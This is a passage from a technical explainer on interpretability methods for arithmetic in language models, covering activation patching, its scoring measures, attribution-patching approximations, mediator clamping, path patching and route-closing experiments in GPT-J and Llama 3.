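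The formula uses only the probabilities of the base and source answers, so it can miss part of an effect. Suppose the base is 25 + 7, the source is 31 + 18, and a module carries only the first operand. After the patch, a model that adds will compute 31 + 7 = 38. The probability of 32 falls, which the second fraction captures, but the probability of 49 need not rise. Stolfo and colleagues chose new values for both operands in each source prompt, so their figures may understate the effects of such modules. Changing one operand at a time avoids this problem.

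### Where the effects were in GPT-J

The main experiments used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each of the four basic operations, Stolfo and colleagues wrote six versions of the question and drew 50 pairs of prompts for each version, 1,200 pairs in all. Two solved examples preceded every question. The operands and results were whole numbers from 1 to 300, so each was a single token and the model gave its answer in one prediction. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2023) points out that this simplifies the task, because the model does not have to read or write multi-token numbers.

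GPT-J answered 67.8 per cent of the questions correctly, ranging from 41 per cent for division to 83 per cent for multiplication. The effects were large in three places:

- **The first-layer MLPs at the operand tokens.** This is unsurprising, because these modules help to represent the very tokens that differ between the prompts.
- **The attention modules at the last token, in layers 11 to 18.** Layer 13 had the largest effect.
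- **The MLPs at the last token, in the middle and late layers.** The effect peaked at layers 19 and 20 for all four operations.

The pattern was similar when the operation changed and the operands stayed the same, for example when the prompt asked for the product of 11 and 7 instead of their sum. The early effects then appeared at the word that names the operation.

Stolfo and colleagues interpret this to mean that early layers process the numbers and the operation, attention moves that information to the last token, and the late MLPs there add information about the result to the residual stream. But the effects alone do not establish the last step, because a module that only relayed the operands would also shift the answer from 32 towards 34.

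### Separating operand carriers from result carriers

To find out what each module carries, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of problems that have the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Replacing a module's activation should have no effect if the module carries only the result, but can still disturb the answer if it carries the operands.

The effects at the operand tokens remained high, and those of the last-token attention modules kept much the same profile, still peaking at layer 13. The effects of the late MLPs fell sharply, and the largest remaining ones were at layers 14 to 18 instead of 19 and 20. These results support the proposed route.

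In this test, a component that supplies all the operand information to later layers can look like a result carrier. If the base is 25 + 7 and the source is 14 + 18, patching a module that carries only the first operand gives 14 + 7 = 21, and patching one that carries only the second gives 25 + 18 = 43. Patching a module that carries both gives 14 + 18 = 32, the same answer as before the patch. This error is unlikely for one MLP, because the residual stream bypasses it, but it is a serious possibility when an analyst patches the whole residual stream or many layers at once.

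To put a number on the change, Stolfo and colleagues define the relative importance of a group of MLPs as

RI = (sum of ln(IE + 1) over the group) / (sum of ln(IE + 1) over all MLPs at all tokens).

The group of interest is the MLPs at the last token from the middle layer onwards.

| Model | Result changes | Result stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
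| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA trained further on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands, after fine-tuning | 24.7% | 13.6% |

The experiments with LLaMA and Goat used only single-digit results, because these models' tokenizer splits longer numbers into digits. The experiment with number words went no higher than twenty.

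Relative importance is a share of the summed scores, not of the total effect. If one MLP's output affects the answer through another MLP, both scores include the same influence. The share can also fall because scores elsewhere have risen.

Akter, Shahriar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interpretation of Large Language Models*, extended the method to powers and roots and reported a fall from 26.5 to 1.8 per cent for GPT-J. However, their example of a pair with the same result is the fourth root of 256 and 2 to the power of 5, which equal 4 and 32. Unless they used different pairs in the experiment, the 1.8 per cent figure does not measure the effect of a swap that preserves the result.

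### Three operands, and two tasks without arithmetic

Questions with three operands, such as the difference between one number and the ratio of two others, were much harder, and Pythia answered only 0.9 per cent of them correctly. Stolfo and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 sets of operands for each of 29 question templates, and its accuracy on new questions rose to 39.7 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the only notable effects were in the early MLPs at the operands and in the last layer at the last token. Afterwards, effects also appeared in the middle and late MLPs at the last token, as they had for two-operand questions. Since these effects and the higher accuracy both appeared after the same training, the result links the late MLPs to the ability to answer.

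The result-preserving figures are less clear. When the swap preserved the result, the relative importance roughly halved both before the training (from 13.5 to 6.7 per cent) and after it (from 24.7 to 13.6 per cent). Before the training, the model almost never found the correct result, so MLPs that encode that result can hardly explain the fall. Something else apparently halved the figure, and it may also explain part of the fall with two operands, where the figures drop by a factor of between 4.5 and 9. Two questions with the same final result can also have different intermediate results, so a module that carries an intermediate result will respond to the swap.

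Two control tasks tested whether the late MLPs matter for any prediction or specifically for arithmetic. In number retrieval, the prompt gives the numbers of two kinds of item that Paul has, and the model must return one of them. GPT-J was 86.7 per cent accurate, and the relative importance of its late last-token MLPs was 8.7 per cent. In factual recall, the prompts had the form "Paris is the capital of", and the two prompts in each pair had different subjects. The relative importance of the late last-token MLPs was 4.2 per cent, and the largest effects were in early MLPs at the subject's name.

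The correct answer changes between the prompts in both control tasks, so their figures are comparable with the 40.2 per cent for arithmetic. Retrieval is the more useful control because its answers are also numbers. Its low figure makes it unlikely that the late MLPs matter for arithmetic merely because they help output a number. This comparison does not establish whether they compute a general sum or a collection of special cases.

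### How much of the fall comes from the measure

The relative change in confidence is lower for a result-preserving swap than for a result-changing one, even when both change the probabilities by the same factor. The logarithm in the relative importance does not remove this difference. If a patch changes each probability by a factor c, the module contributes ln c when the result changes, but only ln((c² + 1) / 2c) when it stays the same. These values are 4.6 and 3.9 for c = 100, a reduction of 15 per cent, and 0.41 and 0.08 for c = 1.5, a reduction of 80 per cent. Weak effects are therefore reduced by a much larger proportion than strong ones, which can change the modules' shares.

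Suppose a network has two early MLPs that each change the probabilities by a factor of 100 and fifteen late MLPs that each change them by a factor of 1.5. These factors are the same in both experiments, but the late MLPs' share is 40 per cent if the result changes and 13 per cent if it does not. The distortion is smaller if a few late MLPs have most of the effect. If two of the fifteen have a factor of 10 and the other thirteen have smaller factors that keep the late MLPs' total the same, the share falls only from 40 to 30 per cent.

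So the measure could explain much of the fall in GPT-J, but it could explain nearly all of it only if the late MLPs' effects had factors of about 1.1 or less. Effects that small are hard to reconcile with the pronounced peak at layers 19 and 20, though small denominators have probably exaggerated the peak too. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the GPT-J experiment with result-changing swaps and found the same kind of peak. They traced its sharpness to the first fraction in the formula, which usually dominates because the base run gives the other prompt's result a tiny probability. Suppose this probability is 0.0001, and patching one layer raises it to 0.01 while patching another raises it to 0.001. The first fractions are then 99 and 9, a ratio of 11 to 1, while the logarithms of the two factors are 4.6 and 2.3, a ratio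 of 2 to 1.

In an appendix to the 2023 study, Stolfo and colleagues try a measure based on logarithms. For a result-changing swap, it adds the rise in the log probability of r to the fall in the log probability of r′. In the worked case this is ln 5 + ln 2 = 2.3. For a result-preserving swap, it takes the absolute change in the log probability of the single result. If each probability changes by the same factor c, a result-changing swap scores 2 ln c and a result-preserving swap scores ln c. This ratio of 2 is the same for every module, so shares calculated directly from these scores would not be distorted in this way. Stolfo and colleagues report that the large effects were in the same places and that both measures support the same conclusions. They do not recalculate the relative importance, so we don't know how large the fall would be without the distortion. Their code is public, and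 the recalculation would need no new method.

Another appendix avoids the problem by counting how often result-preserving swaps change the model's top answer. Patches at layers 19 and 20 were the most likely to turn a wrong answer into the correct one, while patches at layers 14 to 17 were more likely to do the reverse. This is expected if layers 19 and 20 carry the result, since an activation from a run that reached 32 should help a run that missed it. Together with the control tasks, this is reasonable evidence that the late MLPs carry information about the result. The figures of 40.2 and 4.4 per cent are much weaker evidence of how exclusively they do so.

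### Which run to patch

Many patching studies compare a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, with a corrupted one, on which it does not. Denoising inserts clean activations into the corrupted run, and noising does the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

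Noising and denoising can give opposite results. When two components are patched one at a time, only noising reveals them if the behaviour needs both, and only denoising reveals them if either is enough. Denoising a late component can also restore the behaviour by itself even when earlier layers matter, because the late component's recorded activation already reflects what those layers did on the clean prompt.

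When both prompts are valid sums, either can serve as the clean baseline. The same patched run therefore gives a pure indirect effect for one direction of change and, with the sign reversed, a total indirect effect for the other. In the four-cell table, the effect has size 2 when the patched run is on 25 + 7 and size 5 when it is on 25 + 9.

Stolfo and colleagues drew the source and base operands in the same way, so any two problems were equally likely to appear in either order. Over enough pairs, the average effect must therefore be the same in both directions, so they only needed to patch in one. Within a single pair, the effects in the two directions may still differ as much as the 2 and 5 in the table.

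The direction of patching matters more when the prompts differ in kind, for example if random words replace the operands in one of them, or if the analyst requires a correct answer on only one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both methods. The correlation between the rankings was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for a task in which the model completes a range of years and the corrupted prompt differs more. Patching in both directions roughly doubles the computation and shows whether the choice of direction affects the conclusions.

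### Probability ratio or logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, here the logit of r minus the logit of r′, as do Zhang and Nanda. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is roughly a linear function of that stream, so a component that adds 2 to the logit difference will add about 2 whatever the other components do. Its effect on probability depends heavily on the starting probability. For example, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, or from 27 to 73 per cent.

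In the worked example, the logit difference rises from ln(0.02 / 0.40) = −3.0 to ln(0.10 / 0.20) = −0.7, a change of 2.3. This equals the score from the first appendix because the two measures are the same for result-changing swaps. Zhang and Nanda also divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs. If the source run's logit difference is +3.0, the gap is 6.0 and the patch closes 2.3 / 6.0, or 38 per cent, of it.

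The logit difference has two other advantages. It doesn't change when a component raises the logits of all numbers equally, which would increase the probability of the correct result without favouring it over the other. It can also reveal components that work against the correct result. Zhang and Nanda show that measuring probability can miss these components, because a probability already close to zero can barely fall further.

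The main weakness of the logit difference is that a damaging patch can look like a successful one. In the base run, the model gives 32 a much higher logit than 34. If a patch simply disrupts the calculation, this difference shrinks towards zero, as it would if the patch had supplied part of the right information. Measuring each result's log probability separately usually distinguishes the two cases, because a damaging patch lowers the log probability of 32 without raising that of 34 much.

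Accuracy and changes in the top answer are easy to understand, but they hide partial effects. If ten components each slightly raise the score of the correct result, a count of changed answers may register only the one that moves it into first place. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures when searching for components and consider discrete ones more suitable for confirming a finding.

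For a result-preserving swap, r and r′ are the same token, so their logit difference is always zero. Comparing the two kinds of swap therefore requires a measure that can be applied to both in the same way. One option is the absolute change in the log probability of the base prompt's result. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patch moves the model's whole output distribution. It would reflect the shift to 38 in the earlier example, but it also reflects changes unrelated to the calculation.

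### Whole layer, head or neuron

Testing larger components takes less compute and is more likely to show a clear effect. Stolfo and colleagues patched whole modules because testing every neuron was impractical. Even so, testing one type of module in GPT-J took about 15 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Because they patched whole modules, their attention results do not show which heads move the operands, or whether different heads carry different ones. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large components and dividing those that matter.

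Some studies patch several adjacent layers together when single layers have little effect. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual recall, and found peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects of the individual layers. Analysts can therefore attribute a window's effect only to the window as a whole, not to its middle layer.

In their most fine-grained experiment, Stolfo and colleagues patched each of the 4,096 entries in the output vector of GPT-J's layer-19 MLP. They call these entries neurons, although the term more often refers to units inside an MLP. They ranked the entries by their effect on each task and compared the top 400 across tasks. Two random lists of this length would share 9.8 per cent of their entries on average.

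| Tasks compared | Overlap of the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and number retrieval | 22–23% |
| Arithmetic and factual recall | 9–10% |

So the same layer affects all these tasks, but largely through different entries. The overlap with retrieval is more than twice what would be expected by chance, perhaps because both tasks end in a number. The comparison ignores the size of the effects, so the shared entries could make up a much larger or smaller share of the total effect than of the entry count.

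### Exact patching or a gradient estimate

Exact patching requires a separate run for every component and pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by assuming that the output changes along a straight line:

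estimated effect = (M(source) − M(base)) × slope of Y with respect to M, measured on the base run.

If M is a vector, the analyst multiplies entry by entry and adds the products. Computing all the estimates takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation.

Suppose that the patch changes M from 0 to 1 and that Y = 4M − 2M². The true effect is 2, but attribution patching estimates it as 4 because the slope at M = 0 is 4. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found errors of a similar size in practice. Exact effects were on average about half as large as the estimates and only weakly correlated with them (R² = 0.27).

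Estimates that are too small are more dangerous, because the analyst may never check the component. Kramár and colleagues identify two causes:

- **Saturated attention.** When a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, small changes hardly affect the weight and the slope is close to zero. Suppose that the weight depends on a score s through the logistic function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and that the patch changes s from 8 to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, but the straight-line estimate is 0.003. The remedy is to recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the slope only for the rest of the network.
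- **Cancellation.** A component may raise the output by 5 directly and lower it by 4 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the estimate of the indirect part is 25 per cent too large, the total comes to zero. The remedy is to repeat the backward pass with each layer's contribution to the slope removed in turn, and then average the absolute estimates.

Other methods correct for the curve itself. Integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between base and source. In the example above, the slopes at 0, ½ and 1 are 4, 2 and 0, which average to the correct effect of 2. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version that scores all components together. It also uses relevance patching, which replaces the slope with a different backward signal and needs only one backward pass.

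Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a correction term for curvature. In the example, this term is −2, so the corrected estimate is again 2. They also use the ratio of the correction's size to the original estimate as a warning sign. Here the ratio is 2 / 4 = 0.5. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

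They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, plain attribution patching had errors of 7 to 69 per cent. For the task closest to arithmetic, completing a range of years with a later year, the error was 44 per cent in GPT-2 and 20 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced these to 23 and 7 per cent. The correction helped much less with factual recall, and in one case a single large step more than doubled the error.

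Measuring some components exactly can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched a sample of components exactly, took the median error of their estimates and adjusted all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates exactly. They tested the approach on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but not on arithmetic.

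Exact patching is feasible for whole modules in a single model the size of GPT-J, so there is little reason to estimate their effects. For heads or neurons in larger models, attribution patching can produce a shortlist. The analyst should then test the shortlisted components with exact patching, along with a random sample of those left out.

Attribution patching doesn't work with the relative-change score used for result-preserving swaps. That score is zero when the patch changes nothing and positive otherwise, so its gradient at the base run is zero. Attribution patching relies on this gradient and would therefore estimate an effect of zero for every component. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base run has the same problem. The analyst should instead estimate the change in the log probability of the result, then take the absolute value.

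## Holding a mediator fixed and closing routes between tokens

Patching changes an activation while keeping the prompt fixed. To measure how much of the operands' effect bypasses that activation, an analyst can instead change the operands and hold, or "clamp", the activation at a chosen value. Any remaining change in the output is the controlled direct effect of the operands.

### Clamping a partial sum

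A model might answer 4 + 3 + 2 by adding 4 and 3 to get 7, then adding 2. Suppose an analyst suspects that one activation, M, holds the 7. The test takes three runs:

1. Run the model on 4 + 3 + 2 and record M.
2. Run it on 1 + 2 + 2, for which the correct result is 5.
3. Run it on 1 + 2 + 2 again, but overwrite M with the recorded value.

If the first two operands reach the answer only through M, the answer in the third run will stay at 9. A shift towards 5 shows that they also reach it by a route that bypasses M.

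Let Y be the logit of "9" minus the logit of "5", with invented values of 6, −6 and 4 in the three runs. The controlled direct effect with the partial sum held at 7 is

CDE(7) = Y(1 + 2 + 2, M = 7) − Y(4 + 3 + 2, M = 7) = 4 − 6 = −2.

The total effect is −6 − 6 = −12, so the clamp blocks five sixths of it. The top answer is still 9, so the bypass shows up only in the logits.

Other answers are also informative, because M may hold something other than a partial sum. The table gives the answer a model adding correctly would produce in each case. In the last column, the third operand also changes.

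| What M supplies to later layers | Answer to 1 + 2 + 2 | Answer to 1 + 2 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing they use | 5 | 7 |
| The second operand, 3 | 6 | 8 |
| The first operand, 4 | 8 | 10 |
| The partial sum, 7, or both operands | 9 | 11 |
| The final answer, 9 | 9 | 9 |

The analyst needs the second prompt for an activation at the last token, because that activation can hold the final answer. An activation at the token "3" cannot, because the last operand comes after it and a token cannot attend to later tokens.

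Neither prompt distinguishes a partial sum from copies of both operands. Averaging M over all the pairs that make 7, from 1 + 6 to 6 + 1, may not distinguish them either. If the network represents numbers by their size, the average contains 3.5 for each operand, and these still add up to 7.

A more selective clamp replaces only part of the activation. If the columns of a matrix R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together represent the partial sum, the new activation is

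h + RRᵀ(h_recorded − h),

which changes h along those directions and nowhere else. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, also removes from these directions any overlap with the ones that represent a copied operand. This made a large difference in two-step problems where one equation defines b from two digits and another defines a from b. A clamp on b's directions moved the answer in 28 to 35 per cent of pairs with the copy left in, but in only 1 to 3 per cent with it removed. Most of the apparent mediation had come from the copy.

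Merin runs two controls with each clamp. One replaces the whole activation to test whether anything at that location affects the answer. The other replaces a random set of directions to measure how often the answer changes for reasons unrelated to the value. Merin counts a value as used only if the percentage of pairs in which the answer changes is at least 10 points higher with the clamp than with the random replacement.

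### Choosing the value to hold

If the drug in Pearl's example works only when taken with aspirin, it has no direct effect when aspirin is held at zero, but it has one when aspirin is held at a higher level.

Carries could play a similar role in arithmetic. Suppose a bypass matters only when the last addition involves a carry. The analyst will miss it by holding the partial sum at 7, because 7 + 2 needs no carry, but can detect it by holding the sum at 9. To do this, the analyst records M on a prompt such as 5 + 4 + 2 and inserts it into both 4 + 3 + 2 and 1 + 2 + 2. The inserted value then differs from the prompt's own partial sum in both runs. The outcome should compare "11" with "5", because a partial sum clamped at 9 implies the answer 11.

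The analyst should report which prompts supplied the mediator vector as well as "M = 7", because M contains thousands of numbers and many different vectors occur when the partial sum is 7. The analyst should also give the effect at each mediator value before averaging. Pearl shows that in simple cases the average pure direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each mediator value occurs on the baseline prompts. If the effect is −2 for the 80 per cent of prompts without a carry and −5 for the rest, the average is −2.6. This weighting is valid only if the effect at a given value does not depend on which prompts naturally produce that value.

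*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that when there is interaction, subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not give a meaningful indirect effect. If the analyst can compute every run for a single pair of prompts, there are two exceptions. Subtracting the controlled direct effect with the mediator held at its old value gives the total indirect effect, and subtracting the one with the mediator held at its new value gives the pure indirect effect.

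### Path patching

A clamp or an ordinary patch changes a component's output to every later part of the network, while path patching changes it along only one connection.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 32. They took replacement activations from the same sentence with 1701 as the start year. The MLP in layer 10 can affect the output directly or through the MLP in layer 11. To isolate the direct route, they replaced MLP 10's direct contribution to the output with its 1701 version, while layer 11 still received the 1732 version.

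Suppose MLP 10 adds an amount *a* to a logit, MLP 11 squares *a* and adds the result to the same logit, and the replacement raises *a* from 2 to 3.

| What receives the new value of a | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither route | 2 + 4 = 6 | – |
| Direct route only | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 |
| Route through MLP 11 only | 2 + 9 = 11 | 5 |
| Both routes | 3 + 9 = 12 | 6 |

An ordinary patch would measure the combined effect of 6. The effects of 1 and 5 are path-specific effects. Pearl defined these in 2001 by changing selected inputs to each equation and leaving the others at their reference values. The two effects add up to 6 here because the network adds the two contributions at the end. They may not add up to the combined effect when two routes meet inside a nonlinear component, or when the outcome is a probability.

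In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any set of paths. In effect, they copy every component that has more than one recipient, so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The analyst gives the original prompt to the paths hypothesized to matter and a different prompt to the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output will not change. A chain of n components, each with a bypass, has 2ⁿ paths, or over 16 million for 24 components, so in practice analysts test groups of paths.

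The choice of the second prompt determines which cause the analyst is studying. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) applied path patching to LLaMA 2 and found that fewer than 5 per cent of attention heads had a marked effect on arithmetic. Disabling the important heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by about 70 per cent. But their second prompts replaced words that call for a calculation, turning "42 plus 34 is equal to" into "42 nothing 34 is equal to". Both prompts contain the same operands, so a head that only carries the 42 could score close to zero. Their algorithm also holds every other component at its ordinary value, which leaves out any effect a head has through later MLPs.

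### How little communication Llama 3 needs

An analyst can close nearly all the routes between tokens, rather than testing one connection at a time, and see whether the model still works. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) did this with sums such as 4 + 3 + 2, using operands from 0 to 100 and single-token answers. Their main model was Llama 3 8B. They divided its 32 layers, numbered here from 0 to 31, into three stages.

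In the first stage, the tokens "wait". At the end of this stage, the researchers replace each token's activation with its average over many prompts that have the same token in that position but different operands elsewhere. For example, the activation for the 3 in 4 + 3 + 2 becomes an average over prompts such as 81 + 3 + 2 and 16 + 3 + 40. This average can still represent a 3 in the middle of a three-number sum, but it contains no information about the 4.

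In the second stage, only the last token can attend to other tokens. The researchers block the other connections by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero. In the third stage, the last token can't attend to the operands either, so the model must finish the calculation from the information already at that token. In both stages, every token can still attend to itself and to the marker that begins the text, because blocking attention to that marker ruined performance.

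Mamidanna and colleagues measure faithfulness as the restricted model's accuracy on the problems that the full model answers correctly. For A + B + C, faithfulness stayed high with up to 15 waiting layers (0 to 14) and collapsed when a 16th was added. With 15 waiting layers, two transfer layers (15 and 16) were enough for a faithfulness of 0.995. They applied the same restrictions to other operations and to Llama 3.1 8B.

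| Problem | Llama 3 accuracy | Llama 3 faithfulness | Llama 3.1 accuracy | Llama 3.1 faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 0.995 | 99.8% | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 0.944 | 95.6% | 0.974 |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 0.312 | 97.7% | 0.967 |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 0.995 | 95.6% | 0.983 |
| A + B | 96.2% | 0.854 | 95.3% | 0.771 |
| A − B | 89.9% | 0.987 | 51.8% | 0.889 |
| A × B | 93.7% | 0.710 | 73.7% | 0.503 |
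| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 0.887 | 81.4% | 0.779 |

The restricted model cannot form 4 + 3 = 7 at the token "3", because that token receives no information specific to the 4 during the waiting period and has no access to it afterwards. A correct answer therefore does not require a partial sum at that position, although one could still form at the last token.

Llama 3 usually gets A − B + C wrong even without the restrictions, so Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that it does badly under them because its method for these problems is inconsistent. Llama 3.1 can do these problems and has high faithfulness on them, which supports this explanation. But the explanation doesn't work for multiplication, because Llama 3 gets 93.7 per cent of products right without the restrictions and loses 29 per cent of those under them. Either multiplication uses some of the closed routes, or the averaging removes something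 it needs.

Faithfulness also depends on the prompt's wording, so a score applies to an operation in a particular format. For two-number addition, faithfulness rose from 0.854 to 1.000 when the prompt began "The sum of". It fell to 0.005 when the problem was written as a short story about cookies and to 0.001 when it was written as a line of Python, even though the full model answered at least 99.8 per cent of the problems correctly in both formats.

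The way of making tokens wait was critical. The researchers tried four alternatives:

- copying each token's initial embedding forward,
- averaging over random text instead of other sums,
- letting each token attend only to itself and the opening marker,
- processing each token in a separate prompt.

All four gave a faithfulness of zero because the early layers need some context, such as the fact that the prompt is a sum, but they don't need the values of the other operands. An analyst who had tried only these four would have wrongly concluded that the operands must interact early.

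### Testing the same routes in the intact model

Mamidanna and colleagues tested whether the unrestricted model relies on layers 15 and 16 by blocking attention from the last token to the operands in one layer at a time. Blocking it in layer 15 greatly reduced accuracy on every task, and blocking it in layer 16 did so on all but two.

To find the important heads among the 64 in these two layers, they repeatedly removed the one whose loss did the least damage. On A + B + C, the same five heads were enough for 95.5 per cent accuracy in the restricted model and 98.8 per cent in the full one. Three of the five each attended mainly to a different operand. This is good evidence that the restrictions exposed a route the intact model uses, at least for this kind of sum.

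Layer 13 was an exception in the layer-by-layer test. Closing it in the intact model hurt performance on A − B − C, even though the restricted model reaches 0.995 without access to the operands at that layer. The intact model may use an additional route there, or closing the layer may have disturbed later layers without removing anything essential.

Two older models, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, needed more communication between tokens. The waiting stage had to end earlier, the transfer took seven or eight layers, and faithfulness on addition was still only 0.62 and 0.65. The transfer layers chosen for GPT-J, 9 to 16, largely overlap with layers 11 to 18, where Stolfo and colleagues had found the strongest attention effects at the last token.

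### When the operands are no longer needed

*All for One* closed routes and tested whether the model still worked. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, left the routes open and used patching to find the layer by which the last token holds all the information needed for the answer. The task was addition with operands of up to three digits in Llama 3 8B. At each layer, Yan took activations from the run on a source sum and inserted them into the run on another sum, either at the last token alone or at all the other tokens. A patch succeeded if the model then gave the source sum's answer.

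| Layer at which Yan patched | Success, last token only | Success, all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0% | about 99% |
| 17–32 | 100% | about 0% |

In the right-hand column, patching every token except the last changes the operands while holding the last token at its activation from the original sum. From layer 17, this has a negligible effect on the answer, so the controlled direct effect of the operands is close to zero.

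Yan also switched off attention from a chosen layer to the end of the network by setting its output to zero. Accuracy was about zero when this started at layer 17 and at least 99.9 per cent when it started at layer 18. (The paper's text gives 17 as the safe starting point, but its table contradicts this.) The harmless result at 18 is more informative than the collapse at 17, because zero is an unusual value for attention output and might do damage by itself, even if the attention at layer 17 wasn't carrying operands.

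The main text numbers the layers from 1, while the appendix appears to number them from 0. Yan's last essential attention layer is the same as the second transfer layer in *All for One* if numbering starts at 1, and one layer away from it if numbering starts at 0.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a similar sequence in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months and hours. At layer 15, they copied the last token's activation from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday". In 81 per cent of such patches, the model combined the number from the first question with the starting point from the second, here answering Saturday, two days after Thursday. The number of days had evidently reached the last token by layer 15, but the starting day arrived later, by about layer 18, where the result also appeared. Patching at a layer between the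 two arrivals therefore mixes operands from different prompts.

### What a sufficient set of routes proves

If a model still answers correctly with most routes between tokens closed, the open routes are sufficient for the prompts tested, and any information carried only by the closed routes was unnecessary. The intact model may also use the routes that were closed.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote among identical voters. Any majority can determine the outcome, so it passes a test of sufficiency even though every voter took part. Several such groups exist, and a search that stops at the first will miss the others. The same could be true of a network with several correlated ways of estimating a number. When the researchers tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", 8 of its 144 heads accounted for 98.0 per cent of the behaviour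 on their measure. The other 136 could still have been contributing much the same information.

Work on factual recall provides direct evidence of alternative routes. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for small sets of layers that were enough to turn a name such as "Angela Merkel" into a fact such as her mother tongue. They then searched for a second set that could extend deeper into the network, and found a different one for 80.1 per cent of facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7 per cent in Qwen3 8B. In Llama, the first set ended at layer 4.6 on average and the second at layer 13.9. Hochman and colleagues say they do not know whether the undisturbed model uses the deeper layers in this way. Their results show that finding one sufficient route is weak evidence that no other exists, though nobody has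 run the same search on arithmetic.

Closing the sufficient routes and leaving the others open gives complementary evidence. Hanna and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-2, scoring it by the probability it gave to valid end years minus the probability it gave to invalid ones. The score was 81.7 per cent for the full model and 72.7 per cent when only their circuit received the true start year. It fell to −36.6 per cent when everything except the circuit received the true start year, so the remaining routes could not do the task. If the model had still performed well, an alternative route would have been the likely reason. Even then, the circuit might have produced the answer in ordinary runs, because other components can compensate once it is disabled.

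## Deciding whether the located path is a sound computation or a set of shortcuts

Patching, clamping and closing routes can locate the components through which the operands affect the answer, but they do not show which rule those components implement. A group of late MLPs could turn 25 and 7 into 32 by adding them, by recalling a stored answer for that pair, or by combining several rough rules that all favour 32. In each case, patching in the right activations from 25 + 9 could shift the answer to 34.

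A sound algorithm works for every pair of operands in its range, a memorised answer works for one pair, and a rule of thumb works for only some pairs. To explain how the located path computes an answer, an analyst has to state a rule precisely enough to predict which problems the model will get wrong, or what a new intervention will do.

Knowing where the result appears does not always show whether the model uses a sound computation or a set of shortcuts. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, translated the residual stream of GPT-NeoX-20B into token probabilities after every module. On larger sums, the correct result became a likely prediction only around layers 35 to 40 of 44. In 64 per cent of cases, one operand but not the other appeared as the top prediction after an attention module. They suggest that the model treats this operand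 as the argument of a function and gradually transforms the other into the result. But the second operand may be stored in a form that this translation misses, so the observation is consistent with many procedures.

### Rules of thumb in single neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the rule inside individual neurons, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They first located the circuit in the usual way, by patching MLPs and attention heads on bare prompts such as "226 - 68 =". The circuit contained all the MLPs and a few heads (6 each for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication).

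To test the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and computed

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(full model) − NL(nothing)).

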